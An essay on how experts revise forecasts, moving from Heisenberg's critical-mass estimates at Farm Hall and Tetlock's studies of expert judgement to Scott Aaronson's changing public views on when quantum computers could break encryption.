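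Shortly before dinner on 6 August 1945, the British officer in charge told Hahn that the BBC had reported an atomic bomb, and Hahn told the others. Heisenberg asked whether the report had used the word "uranium". It had not, so he decided that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms and that some amateur in America was bluffing. Bernstein and Cassidy print the exchange that followed in *Bomb Apologetics*. A bomb needs nearly pure uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Heisenberg could not believe that the Americans had ten tons of it. Hahn asked why he used to say that 50 kilograms would be enough. Heisenberg said he would rather not commit himself, then said it might take 50, 500 or 5,000 kilograms.

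Heisenberg's disbelief had some basis. In May 1945 Samuel Goudsmit, an American physicist and old friend, had interrogated him and said that the United States had made no effort to build an atomic bomb. The official broadcast at nine o'clock, which described a vast industrial project, convinced the whole group of interned German scientists.

Later that night Heisenberg explained the bomb to Hahn in private. He admitted that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 it needed, because he had never believed that anyone could get it pure. Then he made an estimate. Splitting roughly a kilogram of uranium takes about 80 of the doublings that Szilard had imagined. He took the average distance between collisions to be 6 centimetres. A neutron sets off in a random direction after each collision, so after 80 steps it has typically travelled only √80, or about nine, steps from where it began:

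radius = 6 cm × √80 ≈ 54 cm

Heisenberg said that a ball of this size would weigh about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy calculate 13 tons, more than any bomber of the time could carry. His method was wrong as well as his arithmetic. He had made the ball large enough to contain the whole chain of 80 steps, but a bomb can work even if many of its neutrons escape. If each fission releases two neutrons, the reaction still grows as long as fewer than half are lost. The critical mass is the amount at which production balances the losses, and a ball of that mass has a radius closer to one step than to nine.

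Meyer and Schwarz (2015) report in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* that on 14 August Heisenberg gave the others a lecture that used the right method and arrived at a radius of 6.2 centimetres. A ball of that radius weighs about 19 kilograms, less than a six-hundredth of the weight of the ball in his earlier estimate.

### What historians dispute

The transcripts show that Heisenberg gave a wrong explanation on 6 August and a correct one eight days later. They are incomplete because the British transcribed only the conversations they thought useful. Historians disagree about what he knew during the war.

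Bernstein and Cassidy think Heisenberg was confused about bomb physics until that week, and find no convincing evidence that he had done the calculation before. In *The German Uranium Project* (2000), Hans Bethe concludes from the same mistake that Heisenberg had not been working on a bomb at all. Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed their bomb, so he knew what such work involved. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes Bethe's view that Heisenberg "could have derived the information if he had tried".

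Meyer and Schwarz argue that Heisenberg already knew the critical mass was in the kilogram range. A report to the German army in early 1942 estimated 10 to 100 kilograms, and Hahn remembered hearing 50. They suggest that Heisenberg exaggerated at Farm Hall to hide German knowledge from possible eavesdroppers and keep it as a bargaining chip. They also suggest that he used the 54-centimetre estimate because it was easy to explain to a chemist. But they acknowledge that Heisenberg had laughed at the idea of hidden microphones in July, which weakens the first suggestion, and that there is no hard evidence that he had worked out the theory of a bomb.

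A simpler explanation fits most of this. Someone in the project had produced a reasonable figure by 1942, and Heisenberg had repeated it without deriving it himself. When the news made the question urgent, he did not trust the figure, made a poor estimate and then worked it out properly. This is a guess too, and the argument continues. McCauley (2024), in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, thinks the people arguing have not properly understood one of Heisenberg's wartime papers. Heisenberg did know something about bombs, however. *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995) presents a talk of February 1942 in which he explained to German officials the basics of how to obtain the material for one.

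A second dispute concerns the physicists' motives. On the evening of 6 August the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said that the Germans had failed because the physicists had not wanted to succeed, "on principle". Hahn said he didn't believe it. Later that evening Weizsäcker gave a different reason, that they had all been convinced nobody could finish a bomb during the war. Max von Laue, another of the ten, wrote in 1959 that the group had developed its "version" of events over meals after the news, and that he had heard nobody mention an ethical point of view. Weizsäcker had also suggested a possible bomb material to the army in 1940.

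Some of the German scientists may have been relieved that they had not built a bomb. Heisenberg said he was glad at heart that the project had been for a reactor instead, but he could have been glad of this even if the reasons were technical. Even Gottstein, who defends him, says the project ended because a bomb looked too slow and expensive, not because of moral scruples. Heisenberg used his lecture to correct a mistake. Weizsäcker instead presented the group's failed judgement as a choice it had supposedly made.

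### The defences that Tetlock recorded

Weizsäcker also said that Germany might have had a bomb by the winter of 1944–45 if it had started earlier. The psychologist Philip Tetlock heard many arguments of this kind in a study he began in the 1980s and described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked 284 specialists to forecast political and economic events, usually by dividing ten points of likelihood among three possible outcomes. Collins describes the method in *Expert Political judgment* and notes that the project ran for almost 20 years.

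For some forecasts, Tetlock also asked experts how confident they were in their own view of the forces at work, and how likely each outcome would be if that view was right and if the main rival view was right instead. Their answers determined in advance how much they should revise their confidence after seeing the outcome. Suppose a specialist is 80% sure of her view of a country. She gives a coup a 20% chance if her view is right and a 60% chance if the rival view is. If a coup happens, the odds in favour of her view should fall from 4:1 to 4:3, or 57% confidence, because the coup was three times as likely under the rival view.

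Experts who had been surprised usually revised their views too little. Tetlock divided them into "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. The foxes made about 59% of the revision that their own earlier answers required, and the hedgehogs about 19%. In the example, a fox would drop from 80% to about 67% and a hedgehog only to 76%.

Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that many of the experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. Misremembering their forecasts would have made it hard for them to learn from their mistakes.

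Tetlock grouped experts' explanations for their failed forecasts into seven defences, and in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* he examined how well such defences protect the experts' confidence. Experts whose forecasts had failed accepted these defences more readily than experts whose forecasts had succeeded, and the experts who relied on them most revised their views least. The defences can still be true, and three of them come up often in arguments about technology.

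One defence of the old view is that only the timing was off. This is fair if the forecaster was mainly predicting a direction or gave a wide range of dates. It doesn't work for someone who said "thirty years" about a machine that arrived in five, because the date was the whole claim. When a technology is late, past forecasts give this defence little support. Most of the expert forecasts that Mullins scored were still unfulfilled long after their dates, and few came true late. A forecaster who says a technology is merely late should therefore give a new date and say how many more years without it would change their mind.

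Another defence is that events nearly went the other way. This needs evidence other than the forecaster's own theory. A person who expected Quebec to leave Canada can point to the 1995 referendum, which failed by about one percentage point. Weizsäcker had no comparable evidence, because by the end of the war Germany had neither a working reactor nor the separated uranium for a bomb. Even a real near miss does not justify a confident forecast. The Quebec vote suggests that the chance of secession was roughly even, so anybody who had put it at 95% still has a large correction to make. It also helps to ask whether the forecaster would have called the same narrow margin luck if it had gone his way.

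The third defence is that the mistake was the right one to make. This can justify an action when one kind of error does far more harm than the other, as in Fermi's exchange with Rabi about the ten percent. The Americans built their bomb partly because they feared Heisenberg was building one. In April 1945 they found that his team had only a small test reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction. Preparing for a German bomb had still been sensible, but the defence justifies only the preparation. Anyone who still said in May 1945 that Germany had been close to a bomb would have been wrong.

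A judgement can also be reasonable on the evidence and still contain avoidable mistakes. The political scientist Robert Jervis thought this was true of the American intelligence agencies, which had wrongly concluded before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* quotes a passage about this from a later book of Tetlock's. Jervis thought that correcting the errors would mainly have made the agencies less certain. A scientist who calls an old forecast "reasonable at the time" may be right that the evidence pointed that way but still need to explain why they sounded so sure.

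Tetlock's percentages come from politics, where people can argue for years about what an event meant. Scientists faced with a working machine may do better. Tetlock also took the experts' first answers at face value, but an expert who had answered carelessly might have had good reason to revise their view less than those answers implied.

### Experiments on revising too little and too much

In 1966 the psychologists Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards used bags of poker chips to test how people revise their judgements. The participants knew that a bag held mostly red or mostly blue chips, and in what proportion. They watched the experimenter draw chips and stated the probability of each kind of bag. Their estimates usually moved in the right direction, but not far enough. Paying them for accuracy reduced the shortfall but did not remove it.

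Edwards later gave an example that shows how far people under-revise. One bag is 70% red chips and the other 70% blue, and twelve draws from one of them, chosen at random, produce eight red chips and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the red bag by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so four pairs cancel and four red chips are left over. The odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. People typically answered between 70% and 80%. An answer of 70% would be correct if only one red chip were left over.

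That may be a habit that is sensible outside the laboratory but doesn't suit the experiment. Chips drawn at random are independent, while reports outside a laboratory often share a source. A person who counted twelve newspaper stories about LK-99 as twelve independent pieces of evidence would have gone badly wrong.

Phillips and Edwards also found that the shortfall shrank as each chip became less informative. With very weak evidence, people revise too much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler think this happens because people know which way to revise but are unsure how far, so they revise by a moderate amount however strong the evidence is. The pattern appeared in card experiments, and also in sports betting and financial markets, where people had money at stake.

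When a surprising technology appears, people will probably revise their views too much on the first day if they see a striking video, which is weak evidence, and too little after a second independent replication, partly because it is no longer news. In large forecasting tournaments, the people who revised often and in small steps tended to be the most accurate. Small steps suit a flow of minor news, but someone who gave the technology a 2% chance of arriving needs to make a large revision once its arrival is confirmed.

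### Whether science advances by funerals

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they are persuaded. People often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time." If it were true, older scientists would revise their views so rarely that there would be little point in judging their revisions.

In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the idea that new theories win acceptance because their opponents die, using the reception of Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859). They looked up when 67 British scientists had accepted that species evolve. About three-quarters had done so within ten years, far too quickly for deaths to explain. Those who held out were older on average, but age accounted for less than 10% of the variation in who accepted the idea.

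Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin seem at first to have found the opposite. In a 2019 paper, they studied the fields of 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. The dead scientists' collaborators published much less in those fields afterwards. Other people published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of them were new to the field and seem to have been reluctant to challenge its leader while he or she was alive.

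The results are compatible because the two teams measured different things. Hull and his colleagues asked whether scientists changed their minds, and most did. Azoulay and his colleagues counted who published in a field, which depends on where newcomers think they will be welcome. A leading scientist could discourage newcomers without being wrong about anything. Neither team studied forecasts, and Darwin's theory is only one case. But a scientist's age looks like a poor guide to whether they will revise their judgement, and what they say about the evidence should count for much more.

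### New standards and sudden conversions

A sceptic who responds to a success by asking for a harder test is sometimes moving the goalposts. In 1914 the Smithsonian had the aviator Glenn Curtiss rebuild Langley's failed machine of 1903. With changes to the wings and their bracing, it made short flights over a lake. The museum then exhibited it as the first man-carrying aeroplane "capable" of sustained free flight, without mentioning the changes. It had changed the question from who flew first to whose machine could have flown. Orville Wright sent the Wrights' 1903 aeroplane to a museum in London in protest. The Smithsonian withdrew the claim in 1942 and published a list of the alterations.

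Making a test harder can also be a correction. People who accepted the first video of LK-99 tilting over a magnet, and then asked for measurements on pure crystals, were right to change their standard, because an ordinary magnetic material could pass the old one. That objection would have been just as valid before the video appeared, and it applied equally to results the critics liked. The Smithsonian's change meets neither condition, since nobody there would have credited a rival's crashed machine with the first flight on the grounds that someone could have rebuilt it.

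A critic can also fairly raise the standard for the next stage, provided they say that the old one has been met. Brooks lowered his standard for robot taxis and told his readers, so they can score his forecast by either standard.

Some people overcorrect after being wrong about one thing and become too credulous. Hahn did something like this at Farm Hall, where he said on the same evening that he had expected a bomb to take another twenty years and that the Americans were fifty years ahead of the Germans. Fifty years was far too high. The Germans had mainly lacked the factories. Heisenberg worked out the basic theory in eight days, and the Soviet Union, with the help of spies, tested a bomb four years later.

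The United States government made a more expensive mistake of this sort. After 1945 it spent about $1 billion trying to build an aeroplane powered by a nuclear reactor, and cancelled the project in 1961 without a single nuclear-powered flight. The bomb had shown that a chain reaction could release enormous energy, but this was almost no evidence that a reactor and the heavy shielding needed to protect the crew could be made light enough to fly. The project's supporters may have had other reasons for backing it, including fear of a Soviet version, but the success of the bomb made their promises easier to believe than they should have been.

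### Five tests of a credible revision

A listener can use five tests to tell a real revision from a defence of the old view, even without having heard the original forecast. Nobody has shown that scientists who pass these tests forecast better afterwards, and a person could pass all five and still be wrong.

A revision should state the old claim, its date and how confidently it was held, preferably from a written record. Heisenberg did this from memory on the night of the bombing. He said that about a year earlier an official had asked him whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and that he had answered no "with complete conviction", according to *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, GHDI's online version of the British report. He didn't soften his old answer, though he could have, and it was correct for 1944.

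A scientist who revises a judgement should say what changed. "Things have moved faster than expected" is too vague. The physicist Karl Wirtz was more specific when he said that the Germans had put one man on separating uranium and the Americans might have had ten thousand. If only the speaker's audience or employer has changed, the new view deserves no more weight than the old.

The scientist should then explain how the change made the difference, so that others can look for mistakes in the explanation. When Hahn brought up the figure of 50 kilograms, Heisenberg first said that neutrons travel a long way between collisions, which did not explain why his own figure had grown. In his lecture eight days later, he explained step by step why a small ball was enough, and the others could check his reasoning.

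A scientist who has really revised her view should give a new probability and say what would reverse it. Nobody at Farm Hall did this. An engineer who once said that her machine was thirty years away might now give a commercial version a 40% chance by 2035, up from 10%, and say she would go back to 15% if two outside laboratories failed to reproduce the demonstration by the end of next year. "I was wrong, and it is coming soon" sounds humbler, but it is too vague for anyone to hold her to it.

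Lastly, a credible revision leaves alone the claims that the new evidence does not affect. Kim Budil was right not to bring her date for a fusion power plant forward just because her laboratory had achieved ignition, since ignition did not make the lasers fire faster. A critic may take that for stubbornness, but can check by identifying which obstacle the old claim rested on and whether the demonstration removed it.

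## Quantum computing, 2015 to 2026: a revision made in public

Scott Aaronson, who teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, has blogged about quantum computing since 2005. For most of that time he was known for attacking claims that quantum computers would soon transform AI and finance. By 2026 he was telling readers to replace their encryption at once. Some people accused him of reversing himself, which anyone can check against his dated posts.

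### What he said and when

In *And yet quantum computing continues to progress* (April 2024), Aaronson advised outsiders to follow one number, the fidelity of a two-qubit gate, which is roughly the chance that this basic operation works as intended. He wrote that error correction should become practical at about 99.99%, and that the best figures he had heard that year were about 99.9%. He concluded that it would be surprising if nobody could run millions of gates on hundreds of error-corrected qubits within ten years, "if we really wanted that".

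That September, he stated the condition more plainly in *Quantum fault-tolerance milestones dropping like atoms*. If hardware kept improving as it had for the past year or two, he found it hard to see why useful fault-tolerant machines wouldn't exist within a decade. He called the "if" clause "important and non-removable". When a reader asked what "useful" meant, he suggested about 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a million, which he thought would be enough to simulate electrons in some materials. Breaking RSA-2048 takes more than ten times as many logical qubits.

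In November 2025, in *Quantum computing*, Scott Aaronson called it "a live possibility" that a fault-tolerant machine would run Shor's algorithm before the 2028 US presidential election. People on Twitter who followed quantum stocks thought a well-known sceptic had given in. Gil Kalai, a mathematician who doubts that such machines can work, reported on his blog that Aaronson gave it "a good chance". Aaronson replied to the investors in *Quantum Investment Bros* that by "live possibility" he meant only "I'm not confident this won't happen", and that even factoring 15 on a fault-tolerant machine would count. He had written the sentence mainly to set up a joke about whether the election would take place.

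In the same post he warned against being almost certain either that quantum computers would break 2,048-bit encryption within three to five years or that today's encryption was safe for the next five. He compared the second mistake to most physicists' view of nuclear weapons in 1938 and to his own belief in 2015 that an AI able to pass for a person in conversation was decades away.

By December people were often asking Aaronson why he had changed his mind. A friend paraphrased the question as "A decade ago you said you were 35. Now you say you're 45." The joke implies that his predicted date had stayed the same and only got closer. But he also wrote that the hardware of 2025 had met or exceeded his expectations, and that he now took the companies' plans for 2028 and 2029 more seriously. The passage of time alone can't explain that revision. Its size is hard to measure, because the people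 who complained remembered him saying only that a large machine wasn't imminent.

In the spring of 2026, in *Before we start on quantum*, he told a parable. Every week for twenty years, people ask a man about the latest wolf sighting, and he always answers that he believes in wolves but has seen no sign of one near the town. One evening he hears a howl and sees a large wolf on a hill. When he points to it, the same people laugh and accuse him of crying wolf. The parable is fair about his record, since he had spent years dismissing false alarms. But it relies on that record to win listeners' trust, and they would do better to ask what evidence he has seen.

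At the end of April he issued a formal warning in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* People he trusted more than himself on hardware and error correction were telling him that a machine able to break encryption ought to be possible by around 2029. "Maybe they're overoptimistic," he added, and "I'm not a timing guy." He didn't name these people or say how sure they were.

Aaronson does well on two of the tests for a credible revision. He says what changed, and he leaves unaffected claims alone, still listing much the same few uses for quantum computers as in 1998. But he gives no probability.

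### How the errors fell

Aaronson (2024) said in *Quantum Computing*, a talk to American and Indian security officials, that a two-qubit gate with 50% fidelity would have been enough for a paper in a leading journal in the late 1990s. Fidelity then rose to 90%, 95% and 99%. Google's 53-qubit machine of 2019 reached about 99.5%, and by 2024 several groups had reported 99.9%.

The last few steps are larger than they look because what matters is the error rate, which had dropped from 50% to 0.1% by 2024, a factor of 500, or 2.7 powers of ten. The target of 0.01% is 3.7 powers of ten below 50%, so the laboratories had covered about 73% of the distance; Aaronson put it at three-quarters. In November 2025 he reported that Oxford Ionics had reached 99.99% accuracy, though not yet in a programmable machine with dozens of qubits. Quantinuum's Helios had 98 qubits and achieved 99.92% accuracy between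 any two of them.

Experts quote different thresholds for error correction because it becomes useful gradually as the error rate falls. The standard method, the surface code, stores one logical qubit across a grid of physical qubits. It is useless when about 1% of operations fail and works well when fewer than 0.1% do. At lower error rates, each logical qubit needs fewer physical ones.

In August 2024 Google reported a surface code on 101 qubits whose logical qubit lasted more than twice as long as the physical qubits in it. More importantly, larger grids did better than smaller ones. The size of a code is its distance, d. A surface code takes about 2d² physical qubits and can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors at once. Google's largest had a distance of 7, and each increase of two in the distance roughly halved the error rate. At distance 7 the logical qubit made about one error in 1,000 rounds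 of checking. Ten more halvings would take the distance to 27 and the error rate to

1/1,000 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 1/1,000,000

using 2 × 27², or about 1,460, physical qubits. This agrees with the team's own projection of one in a million with about 1,500 qubits, but the team had not built the larger grid.

Other results from that year need more caution. Microsoft and Quantinuum linked 12 logical qubits with an error rate 11 times lower than without encoding. Craig Gidney of Google pointed out in a comment that the companies had discarded 10 to 50% of their runs, mostly because they had detected an error. Discarding runs helps in a short test but not in a long calculation. In an earlier experiment by the same partners, the share discarded grew by about 5% a round. At that rate, fewer than one run in 100 would survive 100 rounds.

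### How many qubits it takes to break encryption

While the hardware improved, theorists lowered the number of qubits an attacker would need. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* lists the estimates for RSA-2048 as tens of millions, then a million, then 100,000 by February 2026, and finally 10,000. These estimates don't include how long each machine would have to run. The newest figures in the table come from two papers released on the same day in March 2026, one from a group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and one from Google (Quanta Magazine, *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever*, 2026). Elliptic-curve encryption, which protects most cryptocurrencies and many websites, is easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA.

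| Target | Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumed hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting circuits, 0.1% errors, a round of correction every microsecond |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| RSA-2048 | Caltech, 2026 | 100,000 | About three months | Movable atoms, a round of correction every millisecond |
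| RSA-2048 | Caltech, 2026 | 10,000 | About a century | The same |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Google, 2026 | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Fast qubits, such as superconducting circuits |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Caltech, 2026 | 26,000 | A few days | Movable atoms, as above |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Caltech, 2026 | 10,000 | About three years | The same |

A machine with 10,000 qubits is a practical threat only to elliptic curves, because it would take a century to break RSA. For RSA, much of the reduction in qubits comes from running the computation for longer. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* describes the 2025 estimate as a 20-fold decrease in qubits, but the run is also about 20 times as long. The product of qubits and hours is 160 million for the 2019 design, 168 million for the 2025 design and about 220 million for the design with 100,000 atoms. The longer run is still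 worth accepting, because laboratories lack large numbers of good qubits. The atomic design's rounds of error correction are a thousand times slower, so it must also get more done in each round to reach a similar product. Google's new method for elliptic curves reduces the product itself, to a tenth or less of what earlier methods needed.

The Caltech group reduced the number of qubits needed by using a different error-correcting code. The surface code links each qubit only to its neighbours, which suits circuits fixed on a chip. Lasers can hold single atoms and move any one next to any other, which makes it practical to use codes that link distant qubits. These codes fit far more logical qubits into the same array. The group used a language model to help find a code that makes a logical qubit from about four atoms and withstands at least 20 serious errors. A good earlier code of this type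 needed 12 physical qubits for each logical one and withstood at most 12 such errors.

The hardware is well short of what this design assumes. A Harvard group ran algorithms on 280 atoms in 2023. A Caltech team later controlled 6,100 but did no calculations with them, and in September 2025 researchers from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra kept more than 3,000 running for over two hours, according to Harvard's *A potential quantum leap*. The design also assumes that errors are corrected every millisecond for days, which nobody has done. Jeff Thompson, a physicist at Princeton, called the assumed speed "aggressive". Mark Saffman of the University of Wisconsin-Madison wanted to see a million rounds of error correction on 100 or 1,000 qubits first. At the planned speed a million rounds would take 17 minutes, while a three-day attack needs about 260 million. Mikhail Lukin, who leads the Harvard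 group, said the projections were broadly in line with what others had estimated. Thompson and Saffman work for rival atom companies, Lukin co-founded QuEra, and the Caltech group has founded a company, Oratomic, to build its machine, so all of them have a commercial interest.

Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, guessed that the two papers might bring the danger forward by "maybe a year", though nobody knows how many years away it was. That is a small revision for such a large drop in the number of qubits needed, but it is reasonable if keeping the qubits reliable for days is as hard as making enough of them. He also thought the estimates could fall by at most a factor of 100 from here, since a machine needs at least enough qubits to write down the key.

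### Why the largest number factored is a poor gauge

Although errors have dropped a lot, nobody has used Shor's algorithm to factor a number much larger than 15, partly because 15 is unusually easy. Factoring even 21 takes much harder arithmetic, and experiments that claim to have done it typically rely on hints about the answer, according to a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains*. Some devices have factored larger numbers by other methods, but Aaronson dismisses those results because ordinary computers do better and the methods don't scale.

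Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, matched the published records using a home computer from 1981, an abacus and a dog. The joke makes a sound point, because records this easy to match are no evidence that anyone is close to breaking codes. Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, goes further and concludes that quantum computing is "not getting anywhere" (quoted in Bernstein, 2025). That doesn't follow, because records too weak to measure progress can't show that there has been none.

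Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who coined the term "post-quantum cryptography" for encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break, explains in the cr.yp.to blog's *As expensive as a plane flight* (2025) why the largest number factored so far is a poor measure of progress in quantum computing. A graph of the greatest height at which a spacecraft had landed would have stayed flat until 1959, when the Soviet probe Luna 2 hit the Moon, because every earlier landing had been on Earth. Engineers who wanted to know whether a Moon landing was near had to look at how powerful their rockets were and how well they could steer them. For factoring, the equivalent measures are the number of qubits and their error rate.

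Rough arithmetic shows how sudden the change could be. The work in Shor's algorithm grows roughly with the cube of the number's length, so a 32-bit number takes about 33,000 steps and a 2,048-bit one takes 8.6 billion. The latter is close to the seven billion resource-intensive gates that Gidney gives for RSA-2048 in a Hacker News discussion of *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* A machine that makes an error every 1,000 steps couldn't finish either calculation. Once error correction works, going from 32 bits to 2,048 requires an error rate about 260,000 times lower. That takes five or six steps up in code distance if each step divides the errors by ten, or eighteen if each step halves them, as Google's did in 2024. The larger number also needs many more logical qubits, so getting there would still take a great deal of engineering, but most of the scientific doubt would be gone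 by then. Westerbaan (2026), in *If quantum computers were such an imminent threat*, concludes that on the day a quantum computer factors a 32-bit number, the world will already be "uncomfortably close" to broken encryption.

Bernstein's argument is limited because the graph would also stay flat if the technology were a dead end. The absence of a factoring record is about as likely if a useful machine is five years away as if it can never work, so it is little evidence either way. The Moon comparison removes a bad reason for doubt, but it doesn't give a reason to believe that a useful machine is coming.

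A fair measure of progress must be able to show, before the machine exists, that progress is slower than optimists expect. Aaronson suggests asking about two-qubit fidelities and how many extra qubits error correction needs. A tougher test is how often a logical qubit fails in each round when no runs are discarded, and whether that rate keeps falling as the code grows. Aaronson's own milestone, factoring 15 with error correction, is consistent with this. IBM's machine factored 15 without error correction in 2001, so the achievement would be the error correction and the answer would hardly matter. For a public demonstration of codebreaking, Bernstein prefers a small elliptic-curve puzzle with randomly generated inputs, because nobody could know the answer beforehand, whereas whoever made an RSA puzzle may have kept the factors.

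### What could still go wrong

Kalai has the most developed technical case against quantum computers. Error correction works well against scattered, random errors. In slides from 2013, he argued that the noise in a quantum device depends on the calculation it is running, so errors would hit many qubits together and overwhelm the error-correcting code. He conjectured that the error rate of an encoded qubit always stays above some fixed level, however many physical qubits are used to encode it.

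Google's 2024 experiment is evidence against this but doesn't refute it, because Kalai never said what the level was, and it could lie just below what Google reached. Bernstein's more basic objection is that Wi-Fi also relies on error correction, and nobody thinks radio noise adapts to the code a laptop is using. Kalai needs to explain why noise would defeat quantum codes but not ordinary ones. Bernstein looked for an explanation and found none.

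There is also some direct evidence. If each of 1,000 gates works 99.5% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole calculation runs without error with probability

0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

If errors were linked, the success rate would drop faster as machines grew than it would with independent errors. Aaronson says that experiments since 2019 have followed the pattern for independent errors, and he considers this strong evidence against Kalai's position. But in 2024 Google found bursts of linked errors that occurred about once an hour and didn't know the cause, so the question is not fully settled.

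Gidney's caution is more persuasive because he has an obvious interest in the success of quantum computing. In December 2025, in a comment on Aaronson's post, he warned against drawing too much comfort from the lack of surprises so far. In a simple test of memory, Google's error rate had stopped falling at about one in a million, which Google blamed on events such as cosmic rays. A redesign lowered this floor to one in ten billion. But the surface-code experiment in the same paper made about one error in 1,000, so ordinary noise would have hidden even the original floor. A similar problem could be hidden now, and a floor of one in a million would ruin a calculation with seven billion gates. This is why Gidney's own standard is one error in a trillion. Aaronson accepted the point and said he had left room for surprises at larger scales.

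Leonid Levin, one of the founders of computational complexity theory, repeated that quantum computing was a complete hoax when he wrote to congratulate Aaronson on an honour in April 2026. By Aaronson's account, 25 years of experiments had not moved him "even a nanometer". His position may be less dogmatic than it sounds, because he doubts quantum mechanics itself. Someone who expects the theory to fail only in very large systems would still expect a hundred qubits to behave as the theory predicts, and should barely revise their view when they do. But that person should say at what size they expect the failure to appear, as Aaronson asks doubters to do. Aaronson says he would welcome the discovery that quantum mechanics is wrong.

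### Checking forecasts that had dates

People often say that quantum computers have been ten years away for decades. In 2018 the physicist Mikhail Dyakonov wrote that for the past twenty years experts had been predicting them in five to ten years, or in twenty to thirty. When Bernstein asked him for evidence, Dyakonov pointed to a 2002 roadmap with goals for 2012, but the roadmap described those goals as "a desired outcome, not a prediction".

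The cryptographer Michele Mosca did give odds. In 2015 he put the chance that someone would break RSA-2048 by 2026 at one in seven, and by 2031 at one in two. By late 2026 nobody was known to have done it, an outcome to which he had given six chances in seven. Someone who had kept his odds and learned nothing else should now put the chance of success by 2031 at

(1/2 − 1/7) ÷ (1 − 1/7) = 5/12 ≈ 42%

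In 2020 Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel extrapolated hardware trends. They combined the number and quality of a machine's qubits into one figure, roughly the number of almost perfect logical qubits it could support. Their 90% range for reaching one such qubit was 2026 to 2033. For 4,100, about enough to threaten encryption, it was 2029 to 2060. Riedel checked the forecast in a comment under Aaronson's post of September 2024. The forecast for that year was 0.02 to 0.3, and Google's result came to about 0.03. He admitted that landing within such a wide range after four years was not very impressive.

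Riedel and Aaronson disagreed more about what "useful" meant than about the date. Riedel's trend pointed to only about three near-perfect qubits by 2034, so he thought a decade was too soon for anything useful. When Aaronson explained that he meant 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a million, Riedel agreed that this was probably achievable by then, but was surprised that such a machine would teach anyone much.

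The trend also measured only hardware, while better algorithms were reducing the hardware needed. Gidney's 2025 design needs about 1,400 logical qubits, a third of the 4,100 that Sevilla and Riedel assumed. Their measure was growing about a hundredfold per decade, so the better algorithm alone brings the projected date forward by a little over two years. In slides from 2023, Bernstein had called ignoring such advances a common mistake. Bernstein (2026) recalls that at the time he gave a 50% chance that a secret machine would break RSA-2048 by 2029, and a 50% chance that a public one would by 2032.

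The latest survey by the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, is less alarming. Mosca and a colleague asked 26 experts, who on average put the chance of a codebreaking machine at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen, according to Arqit's *Two clocks*. Arqit sells protection against quantum attacks, so it has no reason to understate the danger. These figures put the machine several years later than Mosca's 2015 odds implied. But the institute published the survey in March 2026, so the experts almost certainly answered before the Caltech and Google papers appeared. The a16z crypto article, which gives an investor's view, puts the machine later still. It says public progress doesn't support a five-year timeline and that even ten years is ambitious.

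### Acting before one believes

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains encryption software for the programming language Go, changed his mind within a few months. He had been drafting an article that advised colleagues to protect secret messages immediately but take their time over digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. In April 2026, he wrote in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (Valsorda, 2026) that he now thought they had to finish both by 2029 instead of 2035.

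He wrote that he didn't understand all the physics in the new papers, and that his job was to protect users, not to judge the physics. He therefore asked whether anyone could be sure that a codebreaking machine would not exist in 2030. He didn't see how a non-expert could listen to the experts and put the chance below 1%. Even if the most likely outcome were no such machine in his lifetime, he would still switch, much as Rabi thought a ten percent chance was no comfort when the danger was death.

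A rule of Mosca's shows why signatures became urgent later than secret messages. Let x be the number of years the information must stay secret, y the years it takes to switch to new encryption, and z the years until a machine can break the old kind. There is a problem if

x + y > z

because an attacker can record messages today and read them once the machine exists. Suppose a hospital in 2026 has records that must stay secret for 20 years, and needs five years to switch. A record it sends under the old encryption in 2031 has to stay secret until 2051. If the machine arrives in 2036, an attacker can read that record 15 years too early. The hospital is safe only if no machine arrives for 25 years, and the surveyed experts thought one more likely than not within fifteen.

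A signature usually has nothing to keep secret, so x is about zero and only the time to switch matters. If switching also takes five years, a machine in 2035 leaves four years to spare, while one in 2029 arrives two years before the work is done. Valsorda made the same point in a Hacker News discussion of *A cryptography engineer's perspective on quantum computing timelines*, saying that waiting to replace signatures had been close to an industry consensus until the expected date moved.

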